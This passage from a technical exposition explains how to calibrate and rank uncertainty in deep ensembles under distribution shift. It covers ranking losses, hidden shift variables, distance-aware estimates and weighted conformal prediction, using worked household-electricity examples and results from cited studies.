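For example, suppose the network has classified photograph A correctly 90% of the time and photograph B 60% of the time, and its confidences are 0.95 and 0.90. The confidences are in the right order, but they differ by only 0.05, while the accuracies differ by 0.30. The loss is therefore 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. It reaches zero when the confidence gap grows to 0.30, for instance with confidences of 0.95 and 0.65.

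Moon and colleagues tested ranking on familiar photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured it by the error rate in selective prediction, averaged over all shares of photographs answered. For a ResNet-110 network, the loss reduced this average from 0.0091 to 0.0060 and the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.5 to 1.2 points, while overall accuracy barely changed. For VGG-16, the average fell only slightly, from 0.0071 to 0.0068.

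*Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* uses a similar loss for regression. A network predicts the distance to the object at each pixel of a photograph, and the loss compares random pairs of pixels. If their absolute errors are $r$ and $r'$ and their uncertainties $u$ and $u'$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;(r-r')-(u-u')\bigr).$$

The training procedure treats the errors in this term as constants. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by making its predictions worse.

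Suppose two of the household's days have errors of 7 and 2 kWh and uncertainties of 3 and 4 kWh. The loss is the gap in error minus the gap in uncertainty, 5 − (−1) = 6 kWh, so training raises the first uncertainty and lowers the second. With the days in the opposite order, the loss is positive only if the gap in uncertainty exceeds the gap in error. Over many random pairs, training therefore pushes the gap in uncertainty towards 5 kWh, for example with uncertainties of 6 and 1 kWh.

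Uncertainties of 106 and 101 would also give zero loss. The loss trains differences between uncertainties but not their overall level, and scalar calibration can't subtract the extra 100. An ensemble trained this way would still need the likelihood or CRPS to give its intervals the right width.

In comparisons by Xie and colleagues, the Correctness Ranking Loss reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 0.9 points. For the language model fine-tuned on easy science questions, however, it raised the gap on harder ones from 18.3 to 21.5 points. Its calibration benefit therefore may not carry over to other models or conditions. These results don't show whether it ranks errors better under shift.

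### Extra losses that made no measurable difference

Adding a term to the loss doesn't always change the uncertainty. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) tested four extra losses in an image classifier that compares each photograph's features with a learned typical example of each class. The *margin* loss separates the best match from the second best, the *reconstruction* loss makes the network reproduce the typical examples, the *diversity* loss pushes those examples apart, and the *contrastive* loss groups photographs of the same class. They removed each loss in turn on CIFAR-10, with three random seeds, and measured novelty ranking against CIFAR-100.

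| Version | Calibration error (points) | AUROC for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.4 | 0.833 |
| Without reconstruction loss | 2.4 | 0.826 |
| Without diversity loss | 2.3 | 0.836 |
| Without contrastive loss | 2.4 | 0.833 |

Removing the margin loss gave a calibration error of 2.3 points. None of the differences, including the change in AUROC, was statistically significant. A shallower network had a significantly worse likelihood.

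This is weak evidence against extra losses in general. With three seeds, the test could easily miss a modest benefit. Ray and Srivastava also describe the full model inconsistently. In one place it includes all four losses, and in another it is the simplified version that already omits them. If the second description is right, there was nothing to remove, so the comparison is uninformative.

Even if the result is sound, it isn't evidence against ranking losses, because none of the four losses compares uncertainty with error. The diversity loss separates typical examples within one classifier, not the members of an ensemble. The experiment measured calibration on familiar photographs and how well uncertainty ranked inputs by novelty, but not how well it ranked them by error under distribution shift.

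### When new errors have another cause

The likelihood, CRPS and ranking losses all train the network to recognize which inputs tend to have large errors in the available data. This should carry over under covariate shift, because a trained ensemble's average error at each input doesn't change, so correctly ordered uncertainties stay that way. The main risk is at inputs that were rare in training, where the network had few errors to learn from.

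The learned order can be wrong when the ensemble extrapolates. Suppose the household adds the day of the week as an input. On familiar days, most of the ensemble's large errors come from guests, who visit at weekends, so a ranking loss teaches it an uncertainty of 1 kWh on weekdays and 3 kWh at weekends. In a cold spell, the errors come from the heat pump instead. The prediction is off by 2.5 kWh on a Saturday at −5 °C and by 22.5 kWh on a Tuesday at −15 °C, but if the ensemble extends the pattern it learned, Saturday still has the higher uncertainty. The depth-estimation loss for this pair would be 20 − (1 − 3) = 22 kWh, but the household can't compute it until it has readings from cold days.

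The uncertainty can still rank errors well when the network extrapolates if the new errors have the same cause as the old ones. This may explain why the ranking was good at higher energies in the molecular study, where the training data already included a range of energies. The network may have learned which distortions of a molecule make its energy hard to predict.

These losses, like the diversity terms, don't help with a conditional shift that isn't visible in the recorded inputs, such as the one caused by the household's new electric car.

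## Giving the model an input that identifies the shift

Each member of the household's ensemble computes its mean and its noise estimate from the recorded inputs alone, so two days with the same recorded inputs get the same uncertainty, whatever loss the household trains with. To give the two days different uncertainties, the household has to record an input that differs between them.

### A hidden thermometer setting

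Suppose the household's outdoor thermometer normally averages the temperature over the whole day, but has a battery-saving setting that takes a single reading instead, which can be several degrees off. The setting was on for a random 20% of the days in the records, but the household wrote down only the temperature. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the setting changes the size of the ensemble's errors but not the average electricity use at a given recorded temperature.

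At a recorded 15 °C, the root-mean-square error is 1 kWh with battery saving off and 4 kWh with it on. At 5 °C, it is 1.5 and 6 kWh. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error at each recorded temperature. That variance is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4 at 15 °C, an uncertainty of 2 kWh, and 0.8 × 1.5² + 0.2 × 6² = 9 at 5 °C, an uncertainty of 3 kWh. Once the household records the battery-saving setting, the ensemble can learn a separate uncertainty for each combination of temperature and setting. All values in the table except the temperatures are in kWh.

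| Recorded temperature | Battery saving | Typical error | Uncertainty, setting not recorded | Uncertainty, setting recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | off | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 °C | on | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 °C | off | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 °C | on | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If each day's error equals its typical size, recording the setting raises Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.45 to 1. If the household accepts only the two least uncertain predictions, recording the setting also lowers their average error from 2.5 to 1.25 kWh.

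Giving the model the setting as an input also improves novelty ranking. Without it, the AUROC for telling battery-saving days from the others is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The AUROC is 0.5 for any shift that leaves the distribution of the recorded inputs unchanged, because the uncertainties then have the same distribution before and after the shift.

The other training objectives don't help here. A ranking loss would penalise the model for giving the two 15 °C days equal uncertainty, but raising one day's uncertainty raises the other's by the same amount. A diversity term also widens both intervals equally.

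The hidden setting affects the ranking less if it changes permanently. If battery saving is on every day from now on, the typical errors are 4 kWh at 15 °C and 6 kWh at 5 °C, while the uncertainties are still 2 and 3 kWh. With Gaussian errors, coverage of the 90% intervals drops to 59%, but the uncertainties are still in the right order, and doubling them would correct the interval widths. The ranking fails when some days have battery saving on and others have it off.

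### From conditional shift to covariate shift

Let $s$ be the setting, $x$ the recorded temperature and $y$ the electricity use. The relation between temperature and use is a mixture over the settings:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(y\mid x,s)\,p(s\mid x).$$

Leaving battery saving on changes $p(s\mid x)$, so it also changes $p(y\mid x)$. For an ensemble that uses only temperature, this is a conditional shift. But $p(y\mid x,s)$ stays the same, since a battery-saving day at 15 °C is no different from before. For an ensemble that also uses the setting, this is therefore a covariate shift, because only the frequencies of input combinations change.

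*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves a version of this for missing data. Suppose the household records zero guests whenever it forgets to count them, and it starts to forget more often. It then uses more electricity than before on days with zero recorded guests. Adding a column that marks the forgotten entries turns this conditional shift into a covariate shift if forgetting is random or depends only on inputs the household always records.

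Such hidden variables seem to be common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of conditional shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Image data have fewer conditional shifts because people label the same object consistently across pictures. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model trained on West Virginia data that doesn't record education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, which affects employment, so the relation between the remaining inputs and employment is different there. Collecting the missing variable can cost less than collecting enough Maryland data to train a new model.

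The added input removes the conditional shift only if no other hidden variable changes. If the household buys the electric car in the same month, an ensemble that receives the thermometer setting as an input still fails to predict the extra 10 kWh.

### Shifts that leave a trace in the recorded inputs

An *identifiable shift* is one that a measurement can reveal at prediction time, even if it doesn't measure the shift variable itself. In *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025), a deep ensemble estimates a property of a quantum system from a series of measured time delays. The training systems all had the same Rabi frequency, which describes how strongly an outside field drives the system. This frequency was not an input, but it affects the delays. As the frequency moved away from its training value, the ensemble's uncertainty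 almost always rose.

A set of inputs can also reveal a shift that a single input can't. One recorded temperature of 15 °C doesn't show whether battery saving is on, but a month of temperatures with unusual day-to-day jumps might. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) studies models that receive the input to predict from along with a set of inputs from the same environment. These models were more accurate than ordinary models on two data sets that met the method's conditions. These conditions include that knowing the environment improves the prediction and that the set identifies the environment better than the single input does.

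Some shifts leave no useful sign in the model's inputs. In *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators*, Ibrahim, Burger and Jonathan (2026) trained a *neural operator*, a network that maps one whole function to another. Theirs maps a fluid's velocity at every point to the velocity at a later time. All the training examples had a viscosity of 0.01, and viscosity was not an input. To save computation, the method also runs versions of the network with fewer *Fourier modes*, the wave-like components it works with, and picks the version with the fewest modes that agrees closely with the full network.

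At a viscosity of 0.001, the full network's average error was about 254 times as large as on familiar data, and the share of predictions within a fixed error limit fell from 100% to 0%. But the method still chose an average of 7.31 of the 16 modes, the same as on familiar data, so the disagreement between versions did not reveal the larger errors. At a viscosity of 0.1, the share of predictions within the limit was also 0%, but the average number of modes chosen rose to 11.90. The choice depends only on the starting velocities, so those must also have differed from the familiar ones.

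### The input has to vary in the training data

If battery saving was never on during the two years of records, a column for it would contain only zeros, and the ensemble could not learn what the setting does. The household could still identify the shift from the new value, but the ensemble would have to extrapolate in that input.

In Young's linear model, each member keeps its random starting weight for an input that is always zero in training, such as the battery-saving setting. As in the earlier example of guests and electric cars, the added spread doesn't depend on the setting's real effect, so it can flag battery saving as new but can't show whether it matters. With weight decay, the weight shrinks towards zero during training, and the added spread disappears in this model.

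Vakhshouri encountered a related problem with inputs that barely varied. The plasma networks receive the pressure at many points between the centre of the plasma and its edge. Each input was divided by its standard deviation in the training data, which usually makes training easier. Near the centre, the training plasmas had almost identical pressure profiles, so a small difference in a real plasma became about 100 standard deviations, and the members' predictions diverged. The spread therefore depended mainly on how the inputs were scaled. Setting a minimum for the divisor fixed this without reducing accuracy on familiar plasmas.

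Simulation can supply the missing variation. *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties* (2021) describes networks that outline tissue in brain scans and receive the scanner's settings as inputs. A physics model generates training images for a wide range of settings. The uncertainty in tissue volume was larger for images made with settings outside that range. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the simulated images, and adding the settings as inputs seemed to help only slightly.

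### Better inputs in the plasma study

In Vakhshouri's study, added inputs improved the predictions themselves. One network design received the shapes of two profiles inside the plasma but not the plasma's own shape or the size of its pressure. Adding 15 global quantities, such as the current, the field strength and triangularity, raised a single model's $R^2$ (the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for) from 0.740 to 0.875. Triangularity was the shift variable in the study's main test, but this comparison used in-distribution plasmas.

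In a second set of simulations, the network already had the important inputs but could hardly use them. Resistivity and viscosity were entered as raw numbers between about a millionth and a ten-thousandth, alongside inputs of around one. The network predicted a growth rate of 0.33 for every case with a growth rate above 0.25, even in its training data. Using the logarithms of resistivity and viscosity instead reduced the average error on held-out runs from 0.053 to 0.028 and roughly halved the width of the intervals.

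These changes made the predictions more accurate and, in the second case, the intervals narrower. It's unclear whether the uncertainties also ranked errors better, because Vakhshouri didn't compare the rankings before and after. More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better coverage under shift. Rescaling the profile inputs of a later version reduced its average error on new plasma shapes by 23%, but coverage on those shapes fell from 87.0% to 86.1% because the intervals had narrowed by about 30%.

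Including the shift variable among the inputs doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will rank novel inputs well either. The ensemble in the main shift test received each plasma's outline, but the spread of its predictions separated new shapes from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. It had trained only on the lower triangularities, so it had to extrapolate to the higher ones.

A short list of global quantities can also miss a shift, as with the DIII-D plasma, where only the pressure profile was unfamiliar. At one point partway out from the centre, DIII-D's pressure was 32% of its central value, compared with at least 59% in 95% of the training plasmas. Checking the range of the global quantities was enough to show that the SPARC, ITER and NSTX plasmas were unfamiliar. Vakhshouri had no true growth rates for these real plasmas, so the comparison tests the warnings, not the ranking of errors.

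### Checking the distance from the training data

A range check needs neither an ensemble nor labels. Ibrahim and colleagues tried one on a second neural operator, which uses a map of the permeability of porous ground to predict how a fluid flows through the ground. The check uses the map's *total variation*, the average difference between neighbouring points. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.78 on the 624 calibration maps and from 4.8 to 16.2 on maps from a different generator, so a threshold at 0.78 flags all of the latter before the network runs.

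If new familiar maps are exchangeable with the calibration maps, each has at most a 1/625 chance of exceeding the largest of the 624 calibration values, so the check causes few false alarms. But it doesn't help to predict the unfamiliar maps it identifies. The method already sent all of them to the full network, which was also wrong. In the other experiment, a range check on the fluid's starting velocities would not have revealed the changed viscosity, but a check on a recorded viscosity would have.

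*Distance-aware* models turn the distance from the training data into a continuous uncertainty. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, add such an estimate to a trained robot controller. It uses the variance of a Gaussian process on the controller's internal features $z$:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(Z,z),\qquad k(z,z')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

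Here $Z$ contains the features of the training examples, $K$ contains their similarities to each other, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $\ell$ is a length scale. With a single training example at distance $d$ and negligible $\lambda$, the variance is $1-\exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$. It is 0 at the example, 0.22 at half a length scale, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two.

This measure works only if the network keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. A network can map both to nearly the same internal features, which is called *feature collapse*. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs, can help preserve the distances between inputs, but it requires retraining. Keller and colleagues cite comparisons in which distance-aware single networks matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

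The formula contains no targets or errors, so it can't show on which side of the data the predictions are worse. In the household's heat-pump example, −15 °C and 40 °C are both 15 degrees outside the records, but the errors are 22.5 and 1.5 kWh. Over the example's six days, the Spearman correlation with error is 0.48 for distance and −0.54 for the spread. Distance ranks the errors better there, but it still gives the hot days, which are predicted best, the same uncertainty as equally distant cold days.

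It can also make familiar predictions less well calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests classifiers of satellite images, replacing the usual output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised the calibration error on clear images from about 0.036 to 0.108. A temperature fitted only on clear images couldn't correct for the clouds, because the fit included no information about them.

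### Calibrators that know the conditions

An input that identifies the conditions can also go to the calibrator instead of the network. The predictions then stay the same, but inputs from different conditions get different corrections, so their ranking by uncertainty can change.

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) calibrate an image classifier on images from several sources, called *domains*. They group these images by their internal features and fit a separate temperature to each group. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest group, or one that a regression model predicts from its features. On one benchmark, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.86 percentage points smaller than with earlier methods designed for a single source.

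Calibrating on several domains helps because it makes the calibration images more likely to resemble the new ones. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common an image is in the new domain than in the calibration data, and $L$ the classifier's loss. Under covariate shift, Gong and colleagues show that the average loss differs between the two by at most

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(w)+\mathbb{E}[L^2]\bigr),$$

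with both terms computed on the calibration data. Suppose sketches make up half of the new images but only 10% of the calibration images, and photographs make up the rest. Then $w$ is 5 for sketches and 0.56 for photographs, with a variance of 1.78. With equal shares of each in the calibration data, the variance would be zero. With no sketches at all, $w$ would be infinite for them and the bound would no longer apply.

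When nobody has labelled the conditions, a method can infer them. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) assigns each past period a probability of belonging to each of several economic regimes, such as expansion and recession. To measure the similarity of two periods, the method multiplies their probabilities for each regime and adds the products. A current period with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a similarity of 0.74 to a past period with 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.18 to one with 0.1 and 0.9. When setting the interval width, the method gives more weight to errors from periods that have higher similarity, are more recent, or have similar inputs.

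On 48 economic and financial series, the method's coverage never fell below 80.7%, while a competing method with narrower intervals fell to 75.0% on its worst series. But when Oancea removed parts of the method in turn, all the weighting combined accounted for only a small part of its reliability. The method also adjusts its nominal level based on whether recent intervals contained the true value, which doesn't require identifying the regime. These results are therefore weak evidence for conditioning on regimes.

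Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for groups of inputs on which a classifier is too confident or not confident enough. Suppose a language model answers history and arithmetic questions with 70% confidence. If it gets 80% of the history questions and 60% of the arithmetic questions right, and both are equally common, it looks perfectly calibrated overall. Their method looks for such differences as follows:

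1. For each labelled example, subtract the confidence from the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Train a small network to place the examples in a space where neighbours have similar differences. A penalty keeps it from isolating individual examples, which would only fit noise.
3. For a new input, average the differences of its neighbours and correct the confidence in that direction.

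In the example, the average is 0.1 for history and −0.1 for arithmetic, so the correction ranks the history answers as more reliable. On artificial data with known miscalibration, the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true values. Across four benchmarks and twelve language models, such hidden differences were common, though some models were miscalibrated in much the same way everywhere. The correction reduced calibration error in badly calibrated groups where temperature scaling and isotonic regression were less effective.

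The method can find a group only if the labelled data contain examples of it and the inputs distinguish it from the rest. For example, it could learn that the household's errors are larger at weekends, but not that they are larger with battery saving on, unless something in the records indicates whether it is on.

### Tests with and without the shift variable

No published experiment seems to have trained the same deep ensemble with and without the shift variable and compared how well its uncertainties ranked errors under shift. The closest are two robot studies, one on novelty ranking and one on coverage.

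Keller and colleagues tested novelty ranking on a controller that receives images from two cameras, a written instruction and the robot's state, including its arm position. They attached a separate distance-based estimate to each input and changed one or more inputs at a time. The table gives the AUROC for telling changed starting situations from unchanged ones. The last column uses disagreement between two separately trained controllers.

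| Change | Main camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Robot state | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in German | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Main camera moved | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reported arm position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects that are absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

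An estimate that doesn't receive the changed input can't detect the shift better than chance. The absent-objects test combines a familiar instruction with a familiar scene, so none of the four separate estimates detects the shift. An estimate based on features that the controller computes from all the inputs together reached an AUROC of 1.00.

Combining inputs can also hide a change. One estimate used 2,888 numbers, only eight of which described the robot's state. Its AUROC for detecting the wrong arm position was 0.50. The position was among its inputs but, like the plasma network's raw viscosity, had almost no influence.

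Novelty was a useful but imperfect guide to failure. Types of change that were easier to detect also tended to reduce the robot's success more, with Spearman correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But mild image noise raised the wrist camera's novelty estimate without any observed loss of success. The study compares different distance-based estimates, so it doesn't show how an added input would affect an ensemble's spread.

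In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) tested a calibrator with and without the shift variable on a simulated robot that drives on roads with icy patches. The robot's prediction model assumes normal grip, so it underestimates how far the robot slides on ice. The calibrator sorts situations into groups with a decision tree and fits a separate conformal factor to each group. One version used only the robot's speed and chosen acceleration. The other also used a compressed camera view of the ground. The ranges cover three roads, with a nominal coverage of 90%.

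| | Without camera | With camera |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, normal ground | 96–97% | 90–92% |
| Coverage, ice | 76–82% | 90–91% |
| Region size relative to ideal, normal ground | 1.9–2.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Region size relative to ideal, ice | 0.5–0.7 | 1.0–1.2 |

The regions contain the robot's predicted next position and speed. The ideal region is the model's own region, rescaled to the smallest size that reaches 90% coverage. Without the camera, the calibrator produced regions between the ideal sizes for the two surfaces, too large on normal ground and too small on ice. On one of the roads, all 30 test drives without the camera failed and all 30 with it succeeded.

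The region sizes indicate better ranking between the surfaces, though Marques and Berenson don't report a rank correlation. Before calibration, the model's regions were the ideal size on normal ground and 0.28 times the ideal size on ice. The ideal region is therefore about 3.6 times as large on ice, and the regions with the camera came close to the ideal size on both surfaces. The results don't show how well the calibrator ranked errors within each surface.

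Marques and Berenson keep the prediction model fixed and give the new input only to the calibrator, so the errors to rank are the same with and without it. Adding the input to an ensemble itself would change the ensemble's predictions as well as its uncertainties. If the remaining errors became more uniform in size, the highest possible Spearman correlation would fall, and the measured ranking could look worse even though the uncertainties had improved.

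The calibration data came from other roads, but they had to include ice. The calibrator would assign a surface missing from that data, such as loose gravel, to one of its existing groups and apply a factor fitted on other surfaces.

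## Recalibrating with data from the new conditions

So far, the household's calibration days have all come from its old records, but after a change it can often get some data on the new conditions too. Thermometer readings provide inputs without labels, and a few weeks of meter readings provide labels. Data from earlier changes can show how much faster the errors tend to grow than the uncertainties. All three can improve coverage under some shifts, but they improve the order of the uncertainties much less.

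### Weighting the calibration errors

Suppose days below 5 °C make up 20% of the household's records but 60% of a hard winter, and the household still uses as much electricity at any given temperature as before. This is a covariate shift. Cold days are three times as common as in the records, and mild days are half as common (40% instead of 80%).

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, uses these numbers as weights. It needs no labels from the new conditions:

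1. Train a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from a sample of new inputs. If it gives input $x$ a probability $p(x)$ of being new, the weight is $w(x)=p(x)/(1-p(x))$.
2. Divide each calibration error by its uncertainty, as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and sort the ratios.
3. For a new input $x$, add up the weights of the sorted ratios, starting from the smallest, until the sum reaches a share $1-\alpha$ of $\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)$. The ratio at that point is the factor $\hat q(x)$.
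4. If the calibration weights together don't reach that share, return an infinite interval.

With equal numbers of old and new days, an ideal classifier gives a cold day a 3/4 probability of being new and a mild day a 1/3 probability, so the weights are 3 and 0.5. Only their relative sizes matter, because a constant factor cancels in step 3.

If we know the 19 calibration days and the test day but not which is which, each of the 20 days is equally likely to be the test day when there is no shift. Under covariate shift, each day's probability of being the test day is proportional to its weight. We therefore know how likely the test day's ratio is to fall at each place in the sorted list, and the weighted quantile covers it at least 90% of the time. The method treats the test day's ratio as infinite because it is unknown in advance.

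Suppose four of the household's 19 calibration days are cold, with ratios of 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.5. The calibration weights then sum to 4 × 3 + 15 × 0.5 = 19.5.

| | Mild day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the new day | 0.5 | 3 |
| Its share of the total weight | 2.5% | 13.3% |
| Factor for 80% intervals (2.0 without weights) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Factor for 90% intervals (2.4 without weights) | 3.5 | infinite |

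The 90% interval for a cold day is infinite because the day's own share of the weight exceeds 10%. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the interval is infinite if the calibration inputs' share of the weight is below $1-\alpha$. For a 90% interval to be finite, the calibration weights must sum to at least nine times the new day's weight, and for a 95% interval, at least 19 times.

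### The effective sample size

Uneven weights make the factor depend mostly on a few calibration inputs. The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted inputs would determine it as precisely:

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The household's effective sample size is $19.5^2/(4\cdot 9+15\cdot 0.25)=9.6$, about half of its 19 days. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets would rise from 6.5 to about 9 percentage points, by the formula for ordinary conformal prediction.

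Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. They split the data at random 5,000 times and resampled the test inputs to create a known covariate shift. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases, and intervals with the exact weights covered 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. Coverage varied more between splits with weights than without, and the spread almost exactly matched that of unweighted intervals calibrated on $\hat n$ points.

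The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the new conditions, which would give that input infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. These limits also cap how strongly the method can react to an input that really is unlike the calibration data.

If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of calibration inputs divided by the mean squared weight, which is 2 for the household. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the error of the weighted distribution that supplies the factor shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ only if the mean squared weight is finite, regardless of how large the largest weight can get. If the mean is infinite, a few rare calibration inputs dominate the result and the error shrinks more slowly.

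### Why the weights can change the order

The factor $\hat q(x)$ depends on the new input's own weight, so it has to be recomputed for every input, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes. Because the factor varies, an input with lower uncertainty can get a wider interval. With 80% intervals, a mild day with an uncertainty of 3 kWh gets ±7.2 kWh, while a cold day with an uncertainty of 2.5 kWh gets ±8.8 kWh.

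However, the new order comes from each input's weight, not from evidence about errors on cold days. Every new input uses the same list of weighted ratios, and an input with a larger weight gets its factor from further up the list. Cold days would get at least as large a factor as mild days do, even if all the large calibration ratios came from mild days. Weighting therefore moves inputs typical of the new conditions up the ranking. That can help novelty ranking, but it helps error ranking only if the ensemble underestimates its errors more on those inputs.

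The effect also fades with more data. With 1,900 calibration days in the same proportions, a cold day's own weight is only 0.15% of the total, so weighted conformal prediction multiplies the uncertainties for cold and mild days by nearly the same factor. The resulting ranking is close to the ensemble's original ranking.

### Why the weights cannot correct a conditional shift

The proof assumes that errors at each input have the same distribution as before. When the household buys an electric car, temperatures stay the same, so a good classifier cannot tell old days from new ones. All the weights are then equal, and the method returns the ordinary intervals without any warning, although the predictions are now about 10 kWh too low.

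Recording the changed variable helps only if the calibration data include its new value. With a column for the car, every new day has a value that no calibration day has, so its weight and its interval are both infinite. The infinite interval at least shows that the calibration data don't cover the new conditions. The thermometer's battery-saving setting, by contrast, was on for 20% of the recorded days. If the household records the setting and then leaves it on permanently, the calibration days with the setting on get a weight of 5 and the others get 0. Only about four of the 19 calibration days would then count, which is too few for a finite 90% interval.

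### Weighted intervals on engineering and plasma data

Lawal and colleagues' engineering comparison included a weighted version of conformalized quantile regression, the method from the molecular study. The table gives the share of test cases with an infinite interval and the coverage of the finite 95% intervals.

| Data set | Effective sample size, soft shift | Infinite, soft shift | Coverage, soft shift | Infinite, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
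|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Naval ship | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Turbofan engine | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, where old and new inputs overlap, the method works well if the effective sample is large. Under hard shift, it abstains on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five data sets where the model has to extrapolate. Abstaining is right there because the calibration data contain no errors from the new region.

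The few finite intervals under extrapolation can still be wrong. On concrete older than any in training, the method gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, about eight in each of five runs, and these contained the true value 67% of the time. The correct weight for these inputs is infinite, so every finite interval comes from an error in the estimated weights. Coverage was good for the turbofan engine and the air-quality sensor, but it was not guaranteed there either, because the relation between inputs and target had changed.

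Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with exact weights on the six data sets where they knew the formula, to find out whether bad weights caused the abstentions under soft shift. The method abstained on 28% of cases instead of 26%, with about the same coverage. Most of the difference came from concrete, where the exact weights were more uneven and reduced the effective sample size from 38 to 28. To avoid the abstentions, the method therefore needed more calibration data from the relevant region, not better weight estimates.

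Vakhshouri found the same pattern with plasma shapes. In a test set that was skewed toward high triangularity but overlapped the calibration data, weighting raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1%, with 7.7% of intervals infinite. In the main shift test, which had no overlap, 99.7% of intervals were infinite. The weights identified the new shapes much better than the spread and distance alarms because they came from a classifier trained on a sample of those shapes.

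### Earlier methods for classifiers

In 2020, several groups applied the same weights to classifiers. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, multiply each calibration example's loss by its weight before fitting a temperature or another correction. Under covariate shift, the average weighted loss on old data equals the average loss on new data. They point out that the estimate becomes unreliable when the old and new inputs differ a lot, and that the weights are undefined for new inputs unlike anything in the old data.

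Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* by also training features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy for digit classifiers over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Training → test images | No calibration | Ordinary temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with aligned features |
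|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits → MNIST digits | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST digits → postal digits | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST digits → house numbers | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |

Weighting alone helped greatly in the first case but gave worse calibration than an ordinary temperature in the other two. Aligning the features made the results more consistent, but for house numbers the gap still had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. Park and colleagues attribute this to unstable weights, because few handwritten digits resemble house numbers and the calibration depends on those few.

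Aligning the features makes novelty ranking worse. If familiar and unfamiliar images had exactly the same distribution of features, any uncertainty computed from those features would have an AUROC of 0.5.

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the weights to scale each image's logits, multiplying them by how common the image is in the old data relative to the new. This acts as a separate temperature for each image. Suppose one photograph has a logit gap of 2 between two classes and is half as common in the old data as in the new, while another has a gap of 1.5 and is equally common in both. The first photograph's confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73 and the second's stays at 0.82, so their order reverses. Unlike the reordering in weighted conformal prediction, this doesn't fade with more data, but it also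 depends on how novel each image is rather than on measured errors.

### Recalibrating with a few labels

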